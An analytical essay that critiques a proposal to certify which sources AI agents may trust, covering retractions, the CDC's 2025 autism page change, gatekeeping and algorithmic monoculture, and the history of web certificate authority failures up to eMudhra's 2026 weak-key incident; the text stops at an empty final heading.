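Trusting a source means predicting how reliable its claims will generally be, before reading any particular one. When someone judges a particular claim, the source's record is only part of the evidence. Relying on good sources makes sense because the two judgements usually agree, but a certificate attached to a source can't help when they differ, as when a reliable source makes a false claim or an unreliable one makes a true claim.

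For about a week after Nikon released its firmware, Nikon's position was that its signatures showed where a photo came from, while a photographer called Horshack was showing on a camera forum that they didn't. Under the zero rule, an agent would have accepted a signed statement from Nikon and never seen the forum post. The error would have been brief, because Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4. With a less responsive company, it could have lasted far longer, since outsiders would have had no way to get their evidence to the agent.

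His evidence didn't depend on his reputation either. Anyone could run his picture of a flying pug through a checking tool and see it pass as an authentic photograph. In Bondar's own theory, warrant has three components: observations that support a claim, rules of inference that lead to it, and signed statements from institutions. The scheme uses only the signed statements, so a claim supported by excellent observations but no institution gets zero.

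Zero is also the wrong value for an ordinary amateur who can't demonstrate anything. Suppose an agent thinks the answer to a yes-or-no question is 50% likely to be yes. If a source that is right 95% of the time on such questions answers yes, the agent should move to 95%. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the agent should move to 60%. If three of these 60% sources independently answer yes, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. The zero rule leaves the agent at 50% however many of them agree.

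A defender of the rule could reply that amateurs online are rarely independent. One operator can run a hundred accounts, and an agent that counted each account as a separate source would be easy to fool. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring uncertified sources when an agent is about to change someone's prescription, because keeping out manipulation may then matter more than losing some good evidence. The argument is weaker when the agent is only gathering material for a person to read.

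### When a journal retracts a paper

In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and others that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010. The paper's identity and origin have never been in question, and a digital signature from 1998 would still verify today.

Bondar's opening example of what goes wrong is retracted research, but his scheme would catch a retracted paper only if a registered source passed the retraction on. A database that returned the paper without a notice would sign it like any other, and the agent would give it full warrant. The authority's main sanction, revoking the source's certificate, would also remove thousands of sound papers. An investigator could later use the log to find every answer that relied on the retracted paper. To avoid the error, though, an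 agent needs information about the individual paper, such as a current list of retractions.

### When an agency changes its page

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would pass almost any audit of institutional standing in public health. On its page about vaccines and autism, the agency used to say that studies had found no link between vaccine ingredients and autism. On November 19, 2025, it replaced this with text that called the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research had yet to exclude a link. Good Morning America noted that the new text reflected earlier claims by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., although numerous studies show no association.

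The Associated Press's *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism* (2025) reported outrage among public health and autism experts. The American Academy of Pediatrics accused the CDC of promoting false information, according to Patient Care Online (2025). Researchers interviewed for The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* raised concerns about the agency's credibility.

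The new wording is misleading even though its literal premise is true. No study can rule out every possible link between two things. In *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*, the newsletter writer Mary Pezzulo (2026) illustrates this by observing that no one can rule out that she rode Godzilla to a supermarket during the Trojan War. Her logic is better than the agency's, but under the zero rule an agent would never read it.

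The CDC changed the page again in July 2026, while the Senate was considering Erica Schwartz, President Trump's nominee to run the agency. Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, then backed her, Etzel (2026) reported in *Bill Cassidy backs Trump CDC nominee despite misgivings*. But Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that the page still called the claim not evidence-based. New findings don't explain the agency's position. In August, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

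A reader who came across the new text in November 2025 might well have suspected a hacker. With certificates of identity and origin, a valid signature would have shown that the agency had published it. It would be a mistake, though, for an agent to take the same signature as a reason to believe the text.

Even a very good record of accuracy shouldn't have settled the matter. Suppose that, after considering the existing studies, an agent puts the probability that vaccines cause autism at 1%. A source that is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions then says that they do, which is a stronger claim than the CDC's. The agent should raise its estimate to about 16%. The claim remains unlikely because the agent has to weigh one source's word against everything else it knows. And 95% would be too high for a page that had just changed without new evidence.

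An authority in Bondar's scheme would have had no good options. If it left the certificate in place, agents would keep giving the page full warrant. If it revoked the certificate, agents would also lose the CDC's disease outbreak figures, which may be as reliable as ever. To justify revocation, the authority would also have to judge content, by ruling that the agency was wrong about vaccines.

A certifier could avoid taking a position on autism by setting conditions on how an agency changes its health pages. It might require named scientists to review any change, and suspend the certificate if the agency skipped the review. This could catch a change imposed from above, although a determined health secretary could appoint reviewers who agreed with him.

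More simply, the agent could report the disagreement. It could tell a parent that the CDC changed its page in November 2025, that paediatricians and autism researchers reject the change, and that numerous studies have found no association between vaccines and autism. To do this, it must be able to read sources that disagree with the CDC and compare their evidence instead of their certificates. Bondar's draft has no rule for what an agent should do when two certified sources contradict each other.

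### When a source is good at one thing

A weather service can be excellent on storms and have no expertise in medicine. Bondar accounts for this by tying warrant to a field, which is better than giving each source a single score. Khan and colleagues found that some models already make a similar distinction for the *New England Journal of Medicine* without a certificate.

The fields in the draft are broad, though. "Peer-reviewed medical literature" is one field, so a journal that is strong in cardiology would be certified as equally reliable on psychiatry. Narrower fields would reduce the problem, but each would need its own audits, and few people know a small specialism well enough to audit it without being colleagues or rivals of the applicants.

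The protocol also doesn't stop a certified source from straying outside its field. The checking layer confirms that the source is in the registry and that the signature is valid, but it doesn't check what the question is about. If a weather service's database included a page on heatstroke treatment, the page would arrive with a valid signature and the warrant the service had earned for its forecasts. Bondar acknowledges this gap, which he calls domain mismatch. To close it, the checking layer would have to classify each question and answer by field, but Bondar designed the scheme so that it would never have to interpret content.

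## The argument that certifying sources concentrates power

People could object to the power certifiers would have, even if certifiers learned to measure reliability well. If most AI agents read only the sources on one list, whoever kept that list would decide much of what people could learn from their agents.

### What gatekeeping power is

Gatekeeping power is the ability to decide which information reaches people when they cannot easily notice what is missing or get it elsewhere. A newspaper editor has little of this power if ten rival papers might print an article she rejects, but much more if hers is the only newspaper in the country and readers never hear about the articles she turns down.

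*Fuzziness of Inclusion/Exclusion in Networks* (Nahon, 2011) defines gatekeepers as people or institutions with discretion over whether and how far to control information, and distinguishes several ways they exercise power. Microsoft influenced users' decisions directly when it bundled its own browser with Windows. Twitter limited what people could discuss by capping posts at 140 characters. The kind of power that is hardest to observe affects what people are aware of and want. Nahon's example is Google Instant, a 2010 feature that showed results while people were still typing. Someone in Seattle typing "sand" would see results for Safeway and Sandra Bullock before finishing the word.

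A source policy mostly works in this last way, because people rarely want to read a source they have never come across. Sitra's *Gatekeeping in the digital age* (2022) applies the same theory to search engines, streaming services and social media and says that they gained their power over information "quite inconspicuously."

One can gauge how much power a list of approved sources confers by asking what share of people's questions it affects, whether anyone can see what it excludes, how hard it is to bypass, and whether an excluded source can appeal. A hospital's list of approved drug references does badly only on appeals, while a secret list used by a popular assistant does badly on all four.

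### Why people rely on certifiers at all

Relying on someone else's judgement is often reasonable. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself. He argues that such a belief can be rational if he has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. A person who insisted on checking everything personally would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs.

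Hardwig says that checking one expert by asking another only extends and refines our dependence on experts. When a patient's agent consults a certified drug database, the patient trusts the agent, the agent relies on the certifier, and the certifier trusts the database's pharmacologists. The chain is sound only if someone at the end of it has the evidence, and the patient usually can't tell whether anyone does.

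Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts", signs of interests and biases, and track records. Certification is an appraisal by a meta-expert. It can help a great deal, but a compulsory list of certified sources also makes the other evidence harder to get. For example, a user can't compare two experts' arguments if the agent may read only one of them.

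Certification would also make it harder to use track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice has. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Ordinary people can't check it now, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day can, and can then credit whoever got it right. If agents never read an uncertified source, their users won't learn that it was right, and the certifier's mistake in excluding it will be hard to discover.

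### The argument

The case against certification has four premises:

1. AI agents stand between people and a growing share of what they learn.
2. Users rarely notice when an agent excludes a source.
3. Cost, legal liability and convenience push developers towards the same few lists.
4. Whoever controls a dominant list can make mistakes, or fall under the influence of a government, company or political faction (usually called capture).

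The conclusion is that certification concentrates power over what people learn, even if no one intends it to. Every developer could choose its list in good faith and still help make one certifier dominant.

### How much people learn through agents

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February. About half used chatbots, about four in ten used them to search for information, and six in ten read AI summaries in search results. A few products account for most of this use. Among adults, 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, and about a quarter used Gemini, the next most common.

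The argument is much weaker for news, since only 13% of US adults in that survey used chatbots for it. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% globally in a year, but only 1% of people called AI their main source. Press Gazette reports that this use isn't rising in the UK or the US. Many people may also continue to get information without chatbots, since roughly seven in ten Americans who don't use them say they are unlikely to start within a year.

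The premise is fairly secure for looking things up but doubtful for news. The surveys also count people rather than questions, so someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts as a user. But an agent can have a lot of control over what people learn on some questions without replacing newspapers. For example, a person who reads three newspapers a day may still ask only an agent about taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

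### Whether anyone notices an exclusion

People who get an AI summary seldom look further. Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of Pew, quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, found that Google users who saw a summary clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in 1%. Users who saw no summary clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of questions people asked, because a summary is most useful when a short answer is enough.

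However, publishers who watch their traffic and researchers who count citations can notice exclusions that users miss. IPPR found by counting citations that the BBC was missing from ChatGPT's answers. Some users are also wary. According to the Reuters Institute, chatbot users who click through are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn more about the source.

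Outside scrutiny protects the BBC better than it protects a two-person newsletter on drug side effects, because no think tank will study the newsletter's absence from AI answers. Its owners might see their traffic fall, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was a certifier, a search ranking or how the model itself selects sources. A public registry would help them, because they could look up their newsletter. It would help readers less, since few will check it for sources they have never heard of.

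### Why developers might choose the same list

No certified list dominates among AI agents yet, so the evidence for the third premise comes from other fields. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hiring market in which a few vendors supply most of the applicant-screening software. One vendor, HireVue, had 700 companies as customers, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. Developers of AI agents would have similar reasons to share a certifier. Auditing thousands of sources is expensive, and a developer whose agent has given harmful advice could probably defend a recognised list more easily than a private one.

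Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that it can do harm even when the shared algorithm is better than the methods it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

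If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire simply gets the next name on the same list. With its own evaluators, it would have taken a fresh look at the candidates. The value of that fresh look depends on the following condition:

$$\text{average of }(a_1-a_2)>0\quad\text{when }a_1\neq b_1$$

Here a₁ and a₂ are the true values of the candidates that one ranking places first and second, and b₁ is the true value of the first choice on an independent, equally accurate ranking. The condition means that even when the rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the second firm does better when its rival has a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

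Under these conditions, they prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though the firms would make better hires on average if both kept their human evaluators. Each firm gains from switching but ignores the harm to its rival, which must choose from the weaker candidates who remain.

The proof doesn't apply directly to sources, because any number of agents can read the same database, while two firms can't hire the same person. But there is still a mismatch between private and public interests. A developer that maintains its own list pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to the sources that get a second chance and to the people who eventually hear from them.

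Even in hiring, the damage from monoculture may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare.

Developers might also avoid a shared list because they compete, or because medicine, law and news need different certifiers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. Equally accurate lists could likewise disagree about individual sources, so developers might be able to use different lists without losing accuracy. But having several lists does little good if they all make the same mistakes.

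### Five lists or one

Suppose five developers use five different lists, and each list wrongly excludes 5% of sound sources. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five exclude a given sound source is

$$0.05^5 = 0.0000003125,$$

or about 3 in 10 million. If all five developers share one list with the same error rate, the chance is 5%, or 1 in 20.

Each agent misses 5% of sound sources on average, whether the agents share one list or use independent lists. But with independent lists, a source that one certifier wrongly rejects can almost always reach people through another agent. If the source has found a real danger in a drug, those people can warn others.

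Bommasani and colleagues measure this kind of harm in a general way. They use the term systemic failure for a case in which every decision-maker fails the same person, and they divide the observed rate of such failures by the rate that would arise if the failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{\text{observed rate of systemic failure}}{\text{rate expected from independent failures}}$$

A value of 1 means failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. For the shared list, H is 0.05 divided by 0.05⁵, or 160,000.

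Five separate certifiers would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose one sound source in ten is hard to assess, perhaps because it is small and publishes in a minority language. If each certifier wrongly excludes 41% of these sources and 1% of the others, it still excludes 5% of sound sources overall. But the chance that all five exclude a given sound source rises to about 1 in 860, even if no certifier copies another. For a hard-to-assess source, the chance is about 1 in 86.

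The chance rises to 1 in 100 if all five certifiers copy the same vendor's verdict on a random fifth of sources and judge the rest independently.

| Arrangement | Sound sources each agent misses | Sound sources that every agent misses, per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent lists | 5% | 3 |
| Five lists that struggle with the same tenth of sources | 5% | About 11,600 |
| Five lists that take a fifth of their verdicts from one vendor | 5% | About 100,000 |
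| One shared list | 5% | 500,000 |

A small overlap in the certifiers' decisions therefore removes most of the protection that five lists seem to offer. In the copying example, the certifiers still decide independently four-fifths of the time, but a sound source is about 32,000 times as likely to be left off all five lists as it would be if they always decided independently.

### How independent separate judges really are

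No one seems to have measured how often certifiers of sources make the same mistakes, but there is good evidence about AI models, which certifiers may well use to assess sources. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

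*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some of the models may have seen the answers to some questions in training, which complicates the result. Copies of a single model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The standard formula for the effective number of judges gives the same answer:

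$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times0.68}\approx1.4$$

N is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. These figures come from older models, but more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

Sharing training data may be enough to make models make the same mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Their results for sharing an underlying model were mixed, and in their image experiments, models built separately from scratch had the most failures in common.

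Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of twenty firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

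People may also take too much comfort from agreement between certifiers. Goldman shows why with a calculation. Let H be the claim that a source is sound, and let X and Y be approvals by two certifiers. The strength of their combined evidence is

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose each certifier approves 95% of sound sources and 5% of unsound ones. One approval multiplies the odds that a source is sound by 19. A second, independent approval multiplies them by 19 again, for a total factor of 361. But if the second certifier copies the first, its approval adds nothing and the factor remains 19. Goldman notes that this holds even if the second certifier doesn't always copy the first, as long as it is just as likely to follow the first certifier's mistakes as its correct judgements.

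*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) argues that experts are less likely to reach a mistaken consensus if they decide autonomously and have different perspectives. A regulator who wanted several independent certifiers would therefore have to check whether they share data, methods or suppliers, as well as owners.

### What a shared list does better

One list can still be better than several if it is accurate enough. A shared list that wrongly excluded only 1% of sound sources would serve the average user better than five lists that each wrongly excluded 5%. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulated job market. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms made the best hires with the latest models, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

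A single list may also be fairer to small publishers. With five certifiers, a national newspaper could afford to apply to all five, while a local one might manage only one. In the simulation, when firms had random preferences, someone who applied to thirty firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When all the firms used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely to find one.

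An unsound source is also more likely to get onto at least one list when there are several independent ones. If each of five lists wrongly accepts 5% of unsound sources, the chance that at least one accepts a given source is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With one shared list the chance is 5%, but a source that gets onto it reaches everyone. Whether five lists are better depends partly on whether it is worse for a warning to reach no one or for a dangerous falsehood to reach some people.

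### Mistakes and capture

A strong objection to the fourth premise is that a certifier, though it can make mistakes, has to keep its customers. Nahon argues that gatekeepers depend on the people subject to them, and that Facebook became powerful only because hundreds of millions of people chose to use it. A certifier that excluded good sources might likewise lose developers, and the developers might lose users.

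But Nahon also describes how Facebook, once established, changed its default privacy settings to suit its own interests. Users of an AI agent would have even less influence over a certifier, since they would need to notice its mistakes and find an agent that used a different list. Such an agent may not exist if the third premise is true.

Money can distort judgement without anyone lying. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a certifier has a reason to be lenient with the sources it assesses if they provide its income, or with a government it depends on. Organisations that rate news already commonly face political pressure.

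Several certifiers are harder to capture than one, because a company that wants to suppress a critic must influence all of them. They offer less protection against a government that can pass one law binding every certifier in the country.

### Whether the power is already there

Defenders of certification can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because a few AI companies already have this power. Khan and colleagues found that models tend to prefer the same sources even without a registry. A published list with stated criteria would at least let an excluded newspaper see the decision and challenge it.

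This is a good reason to prefer a published list to a secret one, but a weaker reason to think that certification would reduce the total amount of power. A certified source would still be subject to the search engine's ranking and the model's tendency to favor some sources, so the list would add another point of control. It would also be easier to use deliberately. A developer might struggle to train a model precisely enough to disfavor a single newspaper, but whoever controlled a shared registry could delete one entry and block the newspaper for every agent that relied on the registry.

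The strength of the argument also depends on how agents use the list. Agents can still use uncertified sources if certification is only a label, but a strict filter like Bondar's blocks them. The argument is therefore sound for a dominant list that agents use to exclude sources, and much weaker for lists that only inform an agent's judgement.

### A flawless certifier whom nobody can remove

To test whether mistakes and capture are the whole problem, we can imagine a certifier free of both. This certifier approves every reliable source and no unreliable one, and always will. Every agent must follow the certifier's list, and no one can bypass it or remove the certifier.

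Hardwig holds that experts have rational authority over laypeople in their field, so he would say that people who recognised the certifier's expertise could not rationally reject its verdicts on which sources are reliable. But even a perfect list of sources would keep some true claims from people, because unreliable sources are sometimes right.

People also need different levels of reliability. A patient about to take a pill should want very reliable sources, while a historian of propaganda needs to read unreliable ones. The certifier could know exactly how often each source is right and still have no basis for deciding what the historian may read.

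Both problems would largely disappear if people could tell their agents to read uncertified sources. The list would be just as accurate, and anyone who wanted to rely on it still could.

Even if a certifier were flawless, people would still need a way to know that it was. They would have to compare its decisions with what the excluded sources had said and what later turned out to be true. If their agents couldn't read those sources, they would struggle to tell a flawless certifier from a captured one that hid its mistakes well. They would therefore have good reason to want the power to remove the certifier, even though they would never need to use it on a flawless one.

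## Certificate authorities: how trusted lists have failed on the web

Browsers decide whether a website is genuine by consulting lists of approved certifiers, and since 2011 browser makers have removed more than a dozen certifiers from those lists. Some had been hacked, and others had broken the rules for years. The latest to be removed, an Indian company called eMudhra, had created private keys that anyone with a laptop could work out in under a second.

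### From root store to website

Certificate authorities vouch for the keys of websites, much as they vouch for the keys of C2PA's cameras. A root store is the list of authorities that a browser or operating system accepts by default. The four most important root stores belong to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. A lot of other software copies Mozilla's list.

Suppose the person who takes warfarin opens a pharmacy's website. The pharmacy's server sends a certificate containing the site's web address, its public key and an authority's signature. The authority usually signs with the key of an intermediate certificate, so that its more valuable root key can stay offline. The browser checks that the address matches, that the intermediate signed the pharmacy's certificate, and that a root in the browser's own store signed the intermediate. It also checks that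 the server holds the matching private key. If every check passes, the browser opens an encrypted connection.

The authority itself checks little. It typically asks the applicant to publish a random value on the website or in the site's domain records, then looks for it. Software can do this in seconds, and the nonprofit authority Let's Encrypt charges nothing for it.

The browser has no record of which authority the pharmacy chose, so it will accept a certificate for the pharmacy's address from almost any authority in its store. A company on another continent that the pharmacy has never heard of can therefore vouch for an impostor. A root store can reduce this risk by confining an authority to certain addresses, such as those ending in .tr. A site owner can also publish a record naming the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the site, but the authorities themselves check this record,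 so an intruder inside one can skip the check.

### A hundred ways in

Suppose a root store accepts 100 authorities, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5% a year. Over ten years it is 63%. The pharmacy can't lower this risk by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker will choose a careless one.

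The 0.1% is only an illustration. Real authorities differ a great deal, so removing the few worst would help more than the calculation suggests. Still, an impostor benefits from there being a hundred authorities, just as a sound source benefits from there being five independent lists.

Requiring two authorities to vouch for each site would help a lot, because the chance that at least two of the hundred fail in the same year is about 0.5%. But every website would then need two certificates, so browser makers adopted a cheaper second check after a disaster in the Netherlands.

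### DigiNotar kept quiet

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. One worked for any address ending in google.com. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19 and revoked the fraudulent certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and told neither the browser makers nor the public.

Someone then used the certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses from which browsers had checked whether the certificate was still valid, over 99% of them in Iran. The fraud was discovered in late August because an Iranian Gmail user saw a warning in Chrome and asked about it on a Google help forum. Chrome showed the warning because it had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites could use, a protection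 that a pharmacy's site did not have.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists within days, and it went bankrupt in September. Mozilla initially continued to trust the certificates DigiNotar had issued under a Dutch government programme, because the government vouched for them, but stopped when the government withdrew its assurance. DigiNotar had passed its audits. For almost six weeks, it was the only organisation that could have warned everyone else, and it had strong commercial reasons not to.

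### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency so that outsiders could catch a bad certificate without waiting for the authority to own up. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final copy to public logs, which several organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours.
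3. The authority puts the timestamps into the certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it has timestamps from enough logs that the browser recognises, usually at least two.
5. Website owners, or monitoring services they use, read the logs and look for certificates that nobody requested.
6. An owner who finds one reports it, and the authority has to revoke it.

Chrome and Safari have required this for new certificates since 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers since 2025.

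A dishonest log might try to delete an entry later. To make this detectable, each log combines its entries into a tree of hashes, the short fingerprints that Bondar's scheme also uses. It hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left. For four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the final value is

$$H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big).$$

Changing any entry changes the final value, and outsiders keep copies of the old one. They can also confirm that the log contains a particular certificate without having the whole log. In a log of a billion certificates, a proof takes about 30 hashes (log₂ 10⁹).

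The logs only help if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet service run by the network company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare, which runs its own log monitoring service, admitted that it should have noticed them.

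### Symantec was too large to remove quickly

The logs also revealed improper certificates from Symantec, one of the largest authorities. In 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued test certificates for Google's addresses without permission, and in January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper certificates in the logs. That March, Google said Symantec and its partners had failed to properly validate at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number at 127.

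By Google's count, Symantec's certificates made up over 30% of all valid certificates in 2015. Removing the company overnight would have broken a large part of the web, so Google did it in stages. In April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October it stopped accepting the rest. Symantec sold its certificate business to its rival DigiCert in the meantime. Mozilla still postponed its final step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites hadn't replaced their Symantec certificates.

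Browsers removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists within days, but took about nineteen months after Google's accusation to remove Symantec. DigiNotar's failure was worse, because attackers had used its certificates to spy on Gmail users, which nobody had done with Symantec's. But Symantec's size clearly helped delay its removal, and we should expect the same for a dominant certifier of sources. The more agents rely on a certifier, the more answers suffer when it is removed, and the more reason its customers have to tolerate its failures.

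### Removal for conduct

Browsers later removed authorities even when no attack had occurred. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, and cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Some of the failures were trivial. Entrust had issued roughly 26,000 certificates without a required link to its policy document, an omission nobody could use to attack a website. But the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within days, and it delayed because revocation would inconvenience its customers. Mozilla followed Google, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another authority.

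In May 2025 Google gave similar reasons for dropping two smaller authorities, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock. Chrome would reject any certificate they issued after July 31 but continue to accept older ones.

The argument for such removals is that an authority's handling of a harmless mistake is good evidence of how it will handle a dangerous one, and DigiNotar showed the harm that waiting can do. The argument against them is that identifying "a pattern of conduct" is a matter of judgement. Entrust could argue its case in public, but no outside body could overrule Google.

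### eMudhra's private keys

A private key of the kind eMudhra was creating should be a random number of 384 bits, which has about 10¹¹⁵ possible values. The public key comes from a fixed point *G* on a mathematical curve, which everyone knows:

$$Q = d\times G$$

Here *d* is the private key, *Q* is the public key that appears in the certificate, and the multiplication means adding *G* to itself *d* times by the curve's rules. Calculating *Q* from *d* is easy, but nobody has a practical way to calculate *d* from *Q* if *d* is enormous.

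eMudhra's were tiny. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, describes how he recovered the private keys of eight intermediates by trying 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result matched the certificate, which takes at most 255 steps. The keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Six belonged to intermediates that could issue website certificates, and two to intermediates for signing software. With any of the six, an attacker who could intercept someone's connection could pose as any website.

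eMudhra created the keys on April 30, 2025, at a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which an authority generates its keys. It blamed the flaw on a faulty script, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Two independent audits then missed the flaw, according to Greig's *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (2026). Sectigo cross-signed all eight intermediates that May, so software that had never accepted eMudhra could still accept them because it trusted Sectigo.

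Helme points out that the certificates looked normal, since 4 × *G* is as valid a point as any other. Only someone who tried small numbers as private keys would have found the problem. That test takes less than a second, yet for over 17 months no one who ran it seems to have reported the result. Bondar's draft also leaves it to audits to assess reliability, which is far harder to check than the size of a number.

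eMudhra had made smaller mistakes before. It was late in disclosing an issuing certificate that it had generated on the day of the ceremony, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* record. Another Mozilla Bugzilla record (2025) shows that lists of revoked certificates eMudhra published in June 2025 were signed with the wrong key. Neither mistake pointed to the weak keys, but a browser maker that took conduct as seriously as Google did with Entrust might have asked how eMudhra managed its keys.

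### Three hours for Firefox, years for everything else

A researcher known as Wayne reported the problem on October 17, 2026, with proof. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the website that published the details, he signed the message "We have a problem here" with all eight private keys. Anyone can check those signatures against the certificates.

According to Jackson in Mozilla's public announcement, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the intermediate certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Users didn't have to restart the browser. Chrome blocked the certificates the same evening, Apple on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. eMudhra said it revoked the certificates within 14 hours of confirming the problem and had found no sign of a breach.

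Certificate Transparency logs contained no website certificates from these intermediates, so an attacker couldn't have used a forged one during the previous 17 months against a browser that requires log timestamps. The logs don't cover software signatures, so they can't rule out forged ones.

It doesn't extend to most other programs either. Helme lists curl, Python, Node, Go, Java and git, which programmers use to fetch web pages, packages and code. By default, most of these use a list of authorities saved on disk, don't check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, and ignore the transparency logs. Revoking the intermediates therefore didn't protect them, and each needed a new list. An AI agent that fetches pages through a Python or Node program would have been exposed in the same way, regardless of which domains its source policy listed as trusted, because the policy identifies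 sources by address and the attacker could have impersonated any address.

To help those programs, Mozilla removed the eMudhra root behind the weak intermediates from its shared list on October 20. Jackson warned that this would make some legitimate servers unreachable until they changed certificates. Apple's devices blocked the intermediates automatically, but several command-line tools on Macs ignored the block (Tsai, 2026, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*). Apple fixed the tools on November 9, three weeks after it protected Safari.

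Tsai quotes Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography, predicting a bigger clean-up than the one after Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in software that much of the web used for encryption. Valsorda was referring to forgotten machines and devices that carry their own copy of the list. Greig quotes a similar warning from Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype, who adds that the intermediates weren't due to expire until April 2040. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the keys against such programs before October 17, and there may be no way to find out.

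### How the case has turned out

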